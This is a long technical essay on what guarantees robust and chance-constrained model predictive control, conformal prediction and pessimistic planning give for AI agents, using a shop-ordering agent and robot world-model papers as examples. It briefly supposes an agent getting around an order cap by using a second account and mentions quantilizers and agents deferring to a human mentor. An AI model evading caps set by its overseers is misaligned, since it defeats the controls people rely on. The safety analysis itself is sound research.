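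Imitating the best demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, because the agent has samples from the trusted distribution but not the distribution itself. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI, a related idea, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Their alternative is a system that still maximizes expected utility but gets diminishing returns from additional resources, so it prefers a safe modest gain to a gamble on a large one.

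## Which assumptions do the guarantees rest on, and which fail in an open-ended world?

The guarantees of robust and chance-constrained MPC depend on several assumptions, most of which can hold for a tank with a pump and a level gauge but often fail for an AI agent that deals with customers, suppliers and other agents.

A shop sells one product and leaves the ordering to an AI agent. Customers buy between 8 and 12 cases a day. The agent orders from a wholesaler each morning, and the goods arrive two mornings later. The shop must never run out, and its storeroom holds 25 cases. Because of the delay, the stock in the shop and on its way must cover three days of sales, which average 30 cases but could reach 36. The agent therefore orders enough to bring the total to 36, a margin of 6 over the average. After that, each morning's order equals the previous day's sales. As long as daily sales stay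 between 8 and 12 cases, the shop never runs out and never holds more than 20.

This guarantee needs everything in the first column below.

| Assumption | What fails without it | What control theory offers |
|---|---|---|
| The controller knows the state | The limits, because plans start from the wrong place | An estimator, with extra margin for its error |
| Errors are bounded or have a known distribution | The robust or the probabilistic guarantee | A larger disturbance set, or protection against many distributions |
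| Errors don't depend on the controller's actions | Any margin calculated in advance | Error bounds that vary with the plan |
| The set of actions is fixed | Recursive feasibility, if a needed action disappears | Redesign for the actions that remain |
| The limits use the model's variables | Protection against harms the model leaves out | New sensors and new variables |
| A terminal set exists | Recursive feasibility | A backup controller designed beforehand |
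| The planner finishes in time | The new plan | The rest of the previous plan |

### What the controller can't see

If the shop's computer may overstate the stock by up to 2 cases, raising the target from 36 to 38 restores the guarantee. But if thieves take one case every five days and nobody recounts the stock, the error grows to 6 cases within a month, which uses up the original margin.

An estimator can also weaken a controller that was robust without it. By the 1970s, engineers knew that the optimal regulator, a feedback rule that minimizes a quadratic cost for a linear system, tolerates large errors if it can measure the whole state. The system stays stable even if the actuator has little more than half the effect the model predicts, or many times that effect. When engineers can't measure everything, they usually give the regulator estimates from a Kalman filter, the best estimator for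 a linear system with Gaussian noise. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed with a two-state example that this combination has no guaranteed margin. If the actuator's real effect is m times the modelled one, the system can be stable only if

```
m  <  1 + 1/(d f),     d = 2 + √(4 + σ),     f = 2 + √(4 + q)
```

Here q sets how heavily the cost penalizes deviations, and σ is the assumed strength of the disturbances. No matter how small q and σ are, an actuator 6.25% stronger than the model predicts makes the system unstable. When both are 100, an actuator 0.7% stronger is enough.

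The filter uses the model to estimate the actuator's effect. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the state estimate is wrong, and the regulator acts on it. In this example, raising q or σ narrows the margin, although doing so was a common way to make a design less sensitive. Doyle suggested deliberately making the filter less optimal by designing it for more noise than is actually present. This became a standard technique, which recovers much of the lost margin in many systems but not all. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design.

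In a supply chain, other firms hold much of the information about the state. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had four language model agents play the beer game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Only the retailer sees customer demand. Telling every agent the current demand cut total costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and a volatility analysis helped an older model greatly, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone.

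That experiment concerned a quantity someone could report. To estimate a wholesaler's finances or a competitor's plans, the shop would need a model linking them to something it can measure, and the other firm may have reasons to hide that information.

### Errors outside the expected range

Three days of 14 sales each would leave the shop 6 cases short. In a plant, physics often limits the size of a disturbance, since a pipe can carry only so much liquid, but there is no comparable limit on how many people will want a product after a rumour of a shortage.

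A chance constraint doesn't require a bound on disturbances, but it does require accurate probabilities. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) proves that quantiles are the least robust possible when optimized against, because the best solution's outcomes jump exactly at the quantile. Suppose the wholesaler offers a discount for the right to skip deliveries on its busiest days, which past records put at 4.9% of days. An agent with a 95% chance constraint can accept and hold no extra stock for those days. If the true figure is 5.1%, the constraint fails, and meeting it again takes a whole extra delivery.

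Carlson and Doyle argue more generally in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that optimizing a system against expected disturbances makes it fragile to unexpected ones. Their model is a forest on a grid. A spark lands on a random square, with known probabilities, and burns every tree connected to that square. The forester leaves some squares empty as firebreaks to maximize the number of trees that survive. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, optimized forests kept trees on more than 90% of the squares on average. These forests had many firebreaks where sparks were likely and few where sparks were rare.

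For example, suppose a forester can divide a 100 km strip of forest into 55 patches, and 99% of sparks land in the northern half. The best design has 50 patches of 1 km in the north and 5 patches of 10 km in the south. The table gives the average length that burns.

| Where sparks land | 55 equal patches | Optimized patches |
|---|---|---|
| 99% in the north, as expected | 1.82 km | 1.09 km |
| Evenly along the strip | 1.82 km | 5.50 km |

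Optimizing firebreaks for a forecast of where sparks will land cuts the fire loss by 40% if the forecast is right, but triples it if the sparks are more spread out than predicted. A tree growing in a firebreak does similar damage by letting the fire through. Iterative risk allocation redistributes a controller's safety margins in much the same way, so a wrong forecast exposes it to the same risk.

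Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often design for less than the highest yield. In a reply, *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) argue that maximizing yield is dangerous even when the forecast is correct, because the best design allows rare but enormous fires. They gave the forester an objective that weighs large losses more heavily. In their simulations, this lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, and eliminated fires that destroy the whole forest. They conjecture, without testing it, that the smaller patches in the risk-averse designs would also protect against design flaws and changed spark patterns. They also warn that caution could reduce the yield more in other models.

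*Complexity and robustness* (2002) goes further and treats the combination of robustness and fragility as inevitable in complex designed systems. A model forest can't establish that, and Carlson and Doyle stress that theirs does not represent any specific system. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) applies the idea to infrastructure, where the complexity that engineers add to make a system robust can also make it fragile. For example, automatic reordering prevents everyday shortages, but a bug in the software could empty every shop that uses it on the same day.

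### Dynamics nobody modelled

A model can also leave out part of how the system responds to its inputs, such as a slight flexing in a robot's arm. These *unmodelled dynamics* were a particular problem for adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains as they run.

The stability proofs for adaptive control in the late 1970s assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the system's structure, including how directly its output responds to its input. Real systems always have some fast behaviour that breaks this assumption. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what can then go wrong. The controllers they studied changed each gain at a rate proportional to the error e times a measured signal s. If a disturbance makes both oscillate at the same frequency, the product does not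 average out:

```
s(t) = b + c sin(ωt)
e(t) = a sin(ωt)
average of s(t) × e(t)  =  ac/2
```

The gain therefore drifts in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts. In one simulation, the output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation while a gain kept growing. The gain eventually became large enough to excite fast dynamics missing from the model, and the system became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. If half as much of the disturbance reaches the output, the drift takes four times as long.

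In a commentary in the journal, Karl Johan Åström blamed the data more than the algorithm. A constant target provides only enough information to set one gain, but the controller was adjusting two, so the pair could drift along a line of equally good values. He proposed varying the target slowly and strongly enough to determine both gains, or stopping adaptation when the data are uninformative. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such variation can help, but pointed out that it has to overcome the destabilizing effects, and that even then the controller may tolerate only extremely small model errors.

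Later researchers kept the gains within fixed bounds, a method called projection. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use it in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to obtain robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose states the controller can measure. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) calculates suitable bounds for the example from the 1985 paper. That result covers a stated class of unmodelled dynamics, so a designer still has to know something about what the model leaves out.

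Tube MPC has an answer of its own. Falugi and Mayne (2011), in *Tube-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems with unstructured uncertainty*, treat the missing dynamics as a box with unknown contents. A quantity φ drives the box, and the box's output w disturbs the system. The designer needs only a limit on how strongly the box can amplify φ. In the simplest case, with the box starting close to rest,

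```
if    |w| ≤ γ |φ|
keep  |φ| ≤ c/γ
then  |w| ≤ c
```

and an ordinary tube can handle a disturbance of size c. Their example is a simulated solar power plant in which φ is the difference between the pump's flow and its normal value of 5.53. With γ = 0.19 and c = 0.48, the flow has to stay between 3 and 8, although the pump can go down to 0.8. A smaller c gives a thinner tube but leaves the controller less freedom to act. The controller also coped with unmodelled dynamics about five times as strong as those in the main test and outside the design's limits, which standard MPC did not.

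Falugi and Mayne chose the tightened limits by repeated simulation and acknowledge that this can't ensure the constraints are satisfied exactly. The method also needs a known resting point and a trustworthy γ. But unlike a margin alone, it restricts how strongly the controller may act on whatever it doesn't understand. In the shop, the agent would keep its orders steady. If the wholesaler's unknown reaction to a change in orders is at most half the size of the change, staying within 4 cases of the usual order limits the reaction to 2 cases.

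### When the world responds

Unlike the weather outside a heated building, a shop's sales figures depend on what it orders. Suppose an agent orders a shop's bread, which is delivered every morning and doesn't keep overnight. Demand is equally likely to be 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 cases, and the agent orders the average of its recent sales. If it first orders 10, it misses some sales on busy days and sells 9.4 on average. It then orders 9.4, later 9.04, and eventually close to 8. By then it sells out every day, and its sales forecasts are almost perfect.

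*Performative prediction* studies decisions that change the data they are based on. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) distinguishes a performatively stable decision, the best response to the data it produces, from a performatively optimal one, the best choice once its effect on the data is included. Ordering 8 cases is stable but not optimal.

A margin helps here. If the agent orders one case more than its average sales, it settles at about 10.7 cases, because the extra bread reveals demand it would otherwise miss. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) develops a robust method for decision-makers who don't fully know how their choices change the distribution. In each round, the method solves a robust problem around the reference distribution from the previous round.

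In other cases a margin makes the error larger. Return to the product that keeps, and suppose that when shops hold extra stock, deliveries become less reliable. With a margin of m cases, the daily error is now up to 2 + εm instead of 2. The margin must cover three days of error, so

```
m = 3 (2 + εm),     which gives     m = 6 / (1 − 3ε)
```

The shop needs a margin of 8.6 cases when ε = 0.1 and 60 cases when ε = 0.3. No margin is large enough when ε is one third or more.

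Stores do react to one another in this way. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* analyses a chain of 73 stores and 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When the supplier ran low, stores rushed to build up their own stocks. As a result, the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more the further they are from the final customer, grew by 6% to 19%.

*Bullwhip Effect on SC* (2016) attributes the effect to rational decisions within the structure of the supply chain, which would mean that smarter decision-makers alone can't remove it. The beer game experiments partly contradict this, since Long and colleagues' best agents reduced costs by up to 80% compared with student teams, and most of the gain came from using a better model. But the game leaves out the price changes that cause part of the real effect, and the agents created a new source of variation, with each agent's orders acting as a disturbance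 to the next. Over 30 runs with identical customer demand, the retailer's orders barely changed from run to run, while the distributor's and factory's varied widely, and the variation grew over the weeks.

Control theorists have begun to study systems that react to the controller's policy. Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, give the example of a famous investor whose strategy changes how prices move. They prove that strongly stable systems have a stable policy, one the controller can settle on, if the total sensitivity of the dynamics to the policy is small enough, much as ε must be below one third. For unstable systems, the sensitivity must be smaller at earlier steps under their condition. These results don't guarantee that the system stays within limits.

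People's reactions can also make the controller's task easier than its error bounds suggest. A robot that plans for every path a pedestrian might take can find a crowd impassable and stop. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that better forecasts of each person alone would not fix this, because the robot also needs a model of how people and robots make way for each other. *Frozone* (2020) steers robots away from places where they are likely to get stuck, but notes that it is hard to avoid getting stuck entirely in dense crowds unless people cooperate. A controller that relies on cooperation has a weaker guarantee, since people may not move out of its way.

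### Actions and limits the designer didn't list

The tank's controller can only choose a pump rate. An agent with email and a web browser could also change wholesalers, sign a contract or hire another agent. The proofs still hold if the planner ignores these extra options or the model predicts their effects correctly. Losing an option is more serious because the repaired plan may depend on it. If the plan needs a Sunday delivery and the wholesaler stops delivering on Sundays, recursive feasibility fails. Engineers prepare for known faults by redesigning the controller for the actuators that would remain, so they need a list of possible faults beforehand.

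Someone outside the agent can restrict it to a fixed set of actions. In the beer game, a supply-chain simulation, two older models broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases, so instructions alone were not reliable. A budget that no order could exceed reduced total costs by 25% to 41% for three models, and by 3% for the best one. The budget mainly stopped agents from placing huge orders after a shortage.

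A budget is easy to enforce because the shop already tracks its money. The shop's model has no variable for a limit such as "leave enough for the hospital", so the guarantee is still mathematically correct but doesn't protect the hospital. Engineers can often add a sensor to a plant to measure a missing variable, but the shop's owner would probably have to use a proxy, such as a cap on the shop's share of the wholesaler's deliveries. The agent might get around that cap by ordering through a second account.

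### Where would a safe fallback come from?

Doing nothing is not safe for the shop. If the agent stops ordering, the 36 cases in stock or on order will run out on the fourth or fifth day. If customers suddenly stop buying, cancelling future orders won't prevent an overflow, because those 36 cases will end up in a storeroom that holds 25.

The shop's terminal controller is the rule of reordering whatever the shop sold the day before. The rule works indefinitely, but only while sales stay between 8 and 12 cases and the wholesaler keeps delivering. Unlike the tank's controller, which depends on a pump and gravity, the shop's depends on other people. Someone would have to set up the shop's controller beforehand, with a supply contract, a right to return unsold goods, a cash reserve or a manager ready to take over. The owner could also accept an empty shelf as a safe state and let the shop close,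 though a pharmacy could not easily do that.

Such arrangements can fail together. A wholesaler that promises 12 cases a day to each of 50 shops may be able to supply any one of them, but not all 50 if a rumour makes them order at the same time. The fallback must also cover all the agent's commitments. An agent that has signed leases and hired staff needs a larger fallback than one that only orders stock, so its own earlier decisions can eliminate its terminal set. A planner can guard against this by checking that the fallback covers each new commitment, but only if its model includes that commitment.

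Rohrs and colleagues similarly concluded that, until someone solved the problems they had found with adaptive controllers, engineers should use them only where they could guarantee stability some other way, possibly by switching to a known stable backup.

### When the plan comes late

If the shop's planner misses the morning deadline, it can fall back on its previous plan, as MPC does, and place the order from that. The limits still hold if the other assumptions in the table do.

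A language model can also produce a bad plan on time. The beer game agents gave different orders in identical situations, and the cost of the default setups varied between runs by 26% to 52% of its average. The variation remained when Long and colleagues took a majority vote over 10 or 100 answers. They concluded that the models lacked a stable ordering policy and repeated the same mistakes, such as ignoring goods already on their way. Further training on the costs of the whole supply chain improved reliability the most. A separate check can also reject bad orders, as in the controllers that test a neural network's proposals, but it can only detect effects that its model includes.

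Delay is also more of a problem in a market. The tank's level may change while its controller is computing, so engineers plan from the state they predict for when the computation ends. The shop would have to predict what its competitors will do in the meantime, and one of them might buy the stock that the shop's plan relies on.

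## How well do the guarantees carry over to learned world models?

The tank's guarantee assumes disturbances between −1 and 1, and the shop's assumes sales between 8 and 12 cases a day. Both bounds were known in advance. A world model, which predicts how an environment responds to actions, is usually a neural network trained on recorded data, and its equations don't show how large its errors can be. Researchers therefore measure the errors and use conformal prediction to turn them into a bound, which a robust MPC controller uses as its disturbance set. The tubes and tightened limits then work as before, provided that later errors resemble the measured ones.

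### Measuring the disturbance set

*Split conformal prediction* needs a trained model and some data that played no part in its training. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, set out the procedure:

1. Run the model on n held-out examples and score each prediction by the size of its error.
2. Choose a failure probability δ, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
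3. Use that score as the margin for the next prediction.

With 99 held-out errors from a learned model of the tank and a δ of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. This works if the new error is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest and therefore within the margin. The engineer doesn't need to know the error distribution or how the model works. The scenario approach relies on a similar counting argument.

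If the position in step 2 is greater than n, the margin is infinite, so a finite margin at a 5% failure probability requires at least 19 held-out errors. The 95% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The true coverage of any one margin typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points with 99 errors and 0.7 points with 999.

A tube has to hold for a whole plan. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the allowed failure probability among the plan's steps. For a ten-step plan and a total of 5%, each step gets 0.5%, which requires at least 199 held-out errors. The alternative is to score each run by its largest error, so that one margin covers every step. Then 19 runs are enough, and errors within a run may depend on one another. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses this second method for a planner that parks simulated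 vehicles using camera images. It first divides each error by the typical error at that step, since later predictions are usually worse.

### Planning from camera images

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) combine these error bounds with tube MPC for robots that see only images. An encoder network compresses each image into a few numbers. These numbers and their change since the previous image form the *latent state*, which has 10 to 24 numbers in the tasks with safety limits. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, without predicting an image. For each of these tasks, the researchers trained the model on about 11,000 to 25,000 recorded episodes.

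The disturbance set is an ellipsoid around each prediction:

```
e(k)        =  s(k+1) − f( s(k), u(k) )
score       =  eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e
error set   =  every e with  eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e ≤ q
```

Here s is the latent state, f is the learned model, and Σ describes the shape of the error ellipsoids, since the model may be more accurate in some directions than others. The conformal quantile q sets their size, with the failure probability divided among the steps of the plan. The planner then propagates these ellipsoids forward into a tube using system level synthesis, which optimizes the feedback along with the plan.

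The planner also needs constraints on the latent state, but no single latent number represents "the rope is touching the obstacle". Nath and colleagues train a small classifier on labelled images to give safe states high scores and unsafe states low ones. They then raise the passing score until at most a fraction δ of held-out images of unsafe states would pass.

To keep plans near the training data, the whole tube must also stay inside an ellipsoid that contains 90% of the calibration states. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a similar pair of safeguards: a conformal error set around the latent dynamics and a threshold for unfamiliar transitions.

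### What the theorem covers

Nath and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real latent states and inputs stay inside the tubes for every step of a plan. The theorem has three conditions:

- At each step, the error score met during operation is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
- The error set at the real state fits inside the one the planner used, which it calculated at the planned state.
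- The feedback keeps deviations inside the tube for every disturbance in that set, under a linear approximation of the model.

The last condition leaves a gap because conformal calibration bounds the difference between the network and reality, but not between the network and its linear approximation. If the network curved like s², where s is the deviation from the plan, the linear approximation would be off by 0.01 at s = 0.1 and by 0.25 at s = 0.5. The planning problem has no term for this error, and the proof treats deviations as if they followed the linear approximation exactly. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) includes a linearization term in its equations but omits it from the software because the term is small in practice. That may well be true, but it is an observation about the paper's examples and not part of a guarantee.

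The theorem doesn't cover the constraint checker either. The checker's own guarantee applies to unsafe states that resemble the held-out ones. An optimizer searches for states that the checker passes, so any unsafe states it finds are likely to be ones the checker gets wrong.

A next plan is not guaranteed to exist either. The planning problem has a terminal cost but no terminal set, so the argument for recursive feasibility does not apply. Kim and colleagues do keep a backup, since their planner accepts the first part of a plan only if the vehicle could then stop safely, allowing for the whole tube. However, their theorem assumes that the vehicle carries out the plan without replanning and that the planner's obstacle check is conservative.

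The guarantee also depends on the failure level and the calibration data. Nath and colleagues chose a failure level of 10% for two of their tasks and 40% for the rope. If the 40% applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance of staying in the tube. If it applies to each step, the union bound on failure over the rope planner's ten steps exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The paper's main text describes the calibration data as held out, but an appendix says it comes from "the same expert rollouts used to train the models". Any overlap between the calibration and training data would make the errors look smaller than they would be on new data.

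### Results on three tasks

Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with 35 random pairs of start and goal for each task. In the rope task, two robot arms move a rope past a bump on a table. In the cube task, an arm carries a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. The table compares the full method with versions missing some of its parts. The percentages for the two versions without tubes correspond to 36 runs, not 35.

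| Task | Planner | Safe | Reached goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | Full method with tubes | 100% | 88.57% | 88.57% |
| Rope | Limits and training-data rule, no tubes | 69.44% | 91.67% | 61.11% |
| Rope | Limits only | 77.78% | 91.67% | 69.44% |
| Rope | No limits | 54.29% | 100% | 54.29% |
| Cube | Full method with tubes | 94.29% | 97.14% | 94.29% |
| Cube | Limits and training-data rule, no tubes | 30.56% | 86.11% | 27.78% |
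| Cube | Limits only | 25.00% | 91.67% | 22.22% |
| Cube | No limits | 0% | 82.86% | 0% |

The tubes account for most of the improvement. Their drawback on the rope task was that four of the 35 runs never reached the goal. On the cube task, the full method reached the goal more often than the planner with no limits. Adding the training-data rule without tubes made little difference, and nobody tested tubes without the rule. In a third task, a two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of angles, and every planner that included this limit was safe in every run, with or without tubes. A learned safety filter without calibrated error sets was also safe in every arm run, but in only 37.14% of the rope runs and none of the cube runs.

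If all 35 runs were safe, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. Kim and colleagues had no violations in 288 parking trials, which lowers that upper bound to about 1%. Their planner succeeded in 84.4% of trials with a car, 82.3% with a tractor and trailer, and 99.0% in a photorealistic setting. Without the safety check, it succeeded in 60.4% of the trailer trials and was unsafe in 34.4%.

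The tubes added less than a tenth to the computing time on the rope and cube tasks. Each step still took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds on a desktop graphics card, while the training data for these tasks has 20 steps per second. A moving robot often can't pause for the planner as a simulator can. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used the version with no limits or tubes.

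### How a planner breaks exchangeability

Suppose the tank's learned model is wrong by at most 0.2 cm when the pump runs gently, and by 0.5 to 1 cm when it runs at full power. In the held-out data, operators used full power on 4% of steps, so a margin that covers 95% of the errors is at most 0.2 cm. If a planner uses full power on half its steps, the model's error will exceed that margin on all of those steps. The margin fails because the planner uses full power more often than the operators did, even though the model and the tank haven't changed.

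Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect with 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and an unmodified published world model. They drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones, on which the model tends to be less accurate. As they increased the difference, the coverage of a nominal 90% margin fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%.

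Their remedy weights each calibration error by how much more often the new policy makes that kind of prediction. In the tank, each full-power error would get a weight of 0.5/0.04 = 12.5, and each of the others about 0.52. On the robot data, weights estimated by a classifier restored coverage to 90.9% under the strongest shift. The weighting reduces the effective sample size because a few errors carry most of the weight. In that test, 500 weighted calibration errors were equivalent to about 73 unweighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 increased the effective sample size, but coverage fell to 83.8%.

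Weighting can't help if the operators never used full power, because then there are no full-power errors to weight. Mittal and Gupta also chose the shift themselves and gave the classifier the one feature the shift depended on. A real planner's shift would be harder to estimate, and it changes with the margin. If the tank's margin grows to cover full-power errors, the planner may use full power less often, which would make the weights wrong again.

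The optimizer's curse is a further problem because the chosen plan may look best only because of the model's errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner", so they have to assume that the chosen plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Nath and colleagues support the same assumption by varying starts and goals in their calibration data and by keeping plans close to that data. This excludes the plans least like the calibration data, but the planner can still favour the part of the permitted region where the model's errors most improve how plans look.

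A quantilizer would limit this effect. Suppose it samples whole plans from the distribution that produced the calibration runs, from the same starting states, and keeps the top fraction q. The earlier bound on hidden costs, with a cost of 1 for each run in which the margin fails, then gives

```
chance that an error exceeds the margin  ≤  δ / q
```

If the margin fails on 0.5% of calibration runs and q is 0.1, it fails on at most 5% of the quantilizer's runs, however the errors are distributed. As before, the bound weakens if the quantilizer draws again at every step. None of the robot planners described here limits its choices as a quantilizer does, since each picks the best plan it can find.

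### Leaving the training data

A robot sometimes has to go where it has no data. Srinivasan and colleagues weight calibration errors by distance, so that a record at distance d from the planned state and input has weight ρ^d, with ρ at most 1. They give the unknown new error a weight of 1 and treat it as infinite, so a finite 95% margin requires the records to have a total weight of at least 19. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 records at distance 5 have a total weight of about 31, which gives a finite margin. At distance 6 the total is about 16, and the margin becomes infinite. The margin therefore grows as nearby data thins out, and eventually the planner has no permitted plan.

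The guaranteed coverage is the nominal level minus a gap that depends on how much the new errors differ from the earlier ones. To bound the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the error distribution changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. That is plausible for a car on an even road, but a patch of ice would violate the assumption, and the controller has no data from the ice to reveal this beforehand.

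They tested the method on a simulated car that had to cross a region missing from its training data, where they had also altered the steering and acceleration. The method succeeded in all 10 runs, compared with 8 for a planner without margins and 9 for one whose margin had the same size in every direction. With a simulated quadcopter, the method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 4 for the planner without margins. One of the method's two failures was a numerical fault that didn't cause a crash.

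In a separate test, the car's prediction errors fell outside the calculated ellipsoids when it first reached unfamiliar ground, which is when the bound mattered most. They moved back inside as the controller added new errors to its calibration set. The guarantee also weakens with each replanning step, because each step adds its own failure probability. At the setting in these tests, 0.1/15 per step, the total reaches 100% after 150 steps even if the coverage gap is zero.

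### Calibrating a finished controller

A designer can avoid the shift by calibrating after training is finished. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a control policy and a model together, then freeze both. They record 1,000 runs of the finished policy to calibrate bounds on the model's errors. For each of 2,000 new starting states, they calculate every state the system could reach if the model's errors stay within those bounds. They then calculate the share of starting states from which the system stays safe. Because the policy is frozen before calibration, the same policy produces both the calibration runs and later runs.

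Their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

```
( share verified − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ) ) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)
```

where N is the number of new starting states, α is the conformal failure level and δ allows for an unlucky sample. With their values of 2,000, 10% and 5%, the bound is at most 82.9%, even if every start passes. The proof assumes that conformal coverage holds for each starting state separately, whereas the standard method provides it only on average over starting states. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α avoids this assumption and still gives 82.6%.

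For a pole balanced on a moving cart, the method verified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. No policy trained with another method had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tasks, some of the other policies had long guarantees because they had learned to stay almost in place, which earned very little reward. The method assumes that the controller observes the full state, so it doesn't yet apply to robots whose only input is images.

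An MPC planner with fixed settings is also a policy, so a designer could calibrate it in the same way. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) assumes that the calibration runs and the future run come from the same closed loop. But using a margin calculated from those runs changes the planner, and so the closed loop. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore changes the policy in steps and widens the tube each time in proportion to the size of the change. If a policy change of 0.1 could raise the largest error by 0.3 cm, a change of 0.2 would need 0.6 cm of extra margin. The designer has to know this ratio of error to policy change.

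### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive methods do without exchangeability by correcting the margin after every step. Wu and colleagues, whose update rule appeared earlier, prove a bound on the share of steps that break a limit:

```
violations in T steps / T   ≤   α + ( δ(1) − δ(T+1) ) / (γT)
```

The setting δ stays within a fixed range, so the last term shrinks towards zero over a long run. The bound holds whether the errors come from a changing environment or from the planner's own choices. Simulations of 10,000 steps tested the method on an underpowered car in a valley, with an objective that pushed the car towards breaking its limit. When α was 10%, the method broke the limit on 1.53% of steps, compared with 5.98% for the standard adaptive method. When α was 50%, the rates were 4.85% and 23.37%.

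An adaptive margin guarantees only the average rate of violations over time, so it does not limit the chance of a violation at any particular step. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests for exchangeability during operation and switches to an adaptive margin only if the test fails.

The proof by Wu and colleagues also assumes that some action always satisfies the tightened limit. After enough misses, their margin rises to the largest error that can occur, so every state must have an action that is safe even against that error. They suggest emergency braking or hovering as a recovery policy. Their method therefore shares two requirements with robust MPC, a bound on the errors and a safe fallback.

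### Larger world models

The models in these experiments are small. For the cube task, the network that predicts the next latent state has about 290,000 parameters, not counting the encoder, and covers one robot, one object and one camera angle. General-purpose video world models can have billions of parameters and are meant to predict many kinds of scene. The hardest task Nath and colleagues tried, pushing a T-shaped block into place, needed a latent state of 144 numbers. Their planner succeeded in about 52% of runs on that task without any limits, and they left the task out of the safety tests.

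Conformal prediction works for a model of any size, because it uses only the model's errors. The tubes are harder to scale. Over ten steps, the planner needs 55 matrices to describe how disturbances spread through the state. These matrices have about 32,000 entries in total if the latent state has 24 numbers, and 5.5 billion if it has 10,000. Kim and colleagues avoid some of this growth by translating latent predictions into the vehicle's position and angle before building the tube, which works when a few physical quantities can express the limits.

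Some researchers have measured uncertainty in larger models without bounding what a planner can do with them. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains video models of robot manipulation to estimate their own uncertainty. The estimates were well calibrated on average on test videos from the same dataset. In one case, the model hallucinated a green object in the robot's gripper and marked that part of the image as highly uncertain. A planner could use such a warning to avoid an action, but the warning does not guarantee anything about the actions a planner would choose. The model that Mittal and Gupta tested was also a published one, not built for their experiment, but their coverage result applies only to single predictions and involves no constraints.

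None of these methods guarantees safe planning with a general-purpose world model, and it is unclear whether any other method does. An operator could record thousands of runs of a fixed job, such as sorting parcels in one warehouse, and calibrate on them. The shop's agent could do the same for its daily bread orders. But if the agent considers signing a ten-year lease, it has no set of similar past decisions from which to compute a quantile.

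## What can be guaranteed when the set of possible models is unrestricted?

For decisions with no record of similar cases, such as the ten-year lease, some researchers start from a very broad class of models of the world. They require a plan to do well, or an action to be safe, under every model that is still plausible. This requirement has the same form as robust MPC or a chance constraint, but a set of hypotheses replaces the disturbance set.

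The set of possible models can't include every model that fits the data. For any action, some model fits everything seen so far and predicts disaster if the agent takes that action now. For example, past data can't rule out that the wholesaler will collapse the next time the shop orders 11 cases. A planner that had to be safe under every such model would therefore have no permitted action. The only guarantees left would be about the agent itself. An engineer could prove that a program never orders more than 12 cases, whatever the world is like, but couldn't prove that ordering 12 cases is safe.

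The proposals therefore give each model a prior probability, update it as data arrive, and ignore the models that end up least probable.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent whose models form a countable class, which could be as broad as all models that a computer can simulate. At each step, the agent does the following:

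1. It ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across the models it kept.
3. It either follows that policy or lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. It is more likely to defer when it believes the mentor might do much better, and it always defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

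The second step is min-max MPC with models in place of disturbances. Now take any event E that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that

```
Pr[ the agent never causes E for the first time ]  ≥  1 − (1 − β) / (c w)
```

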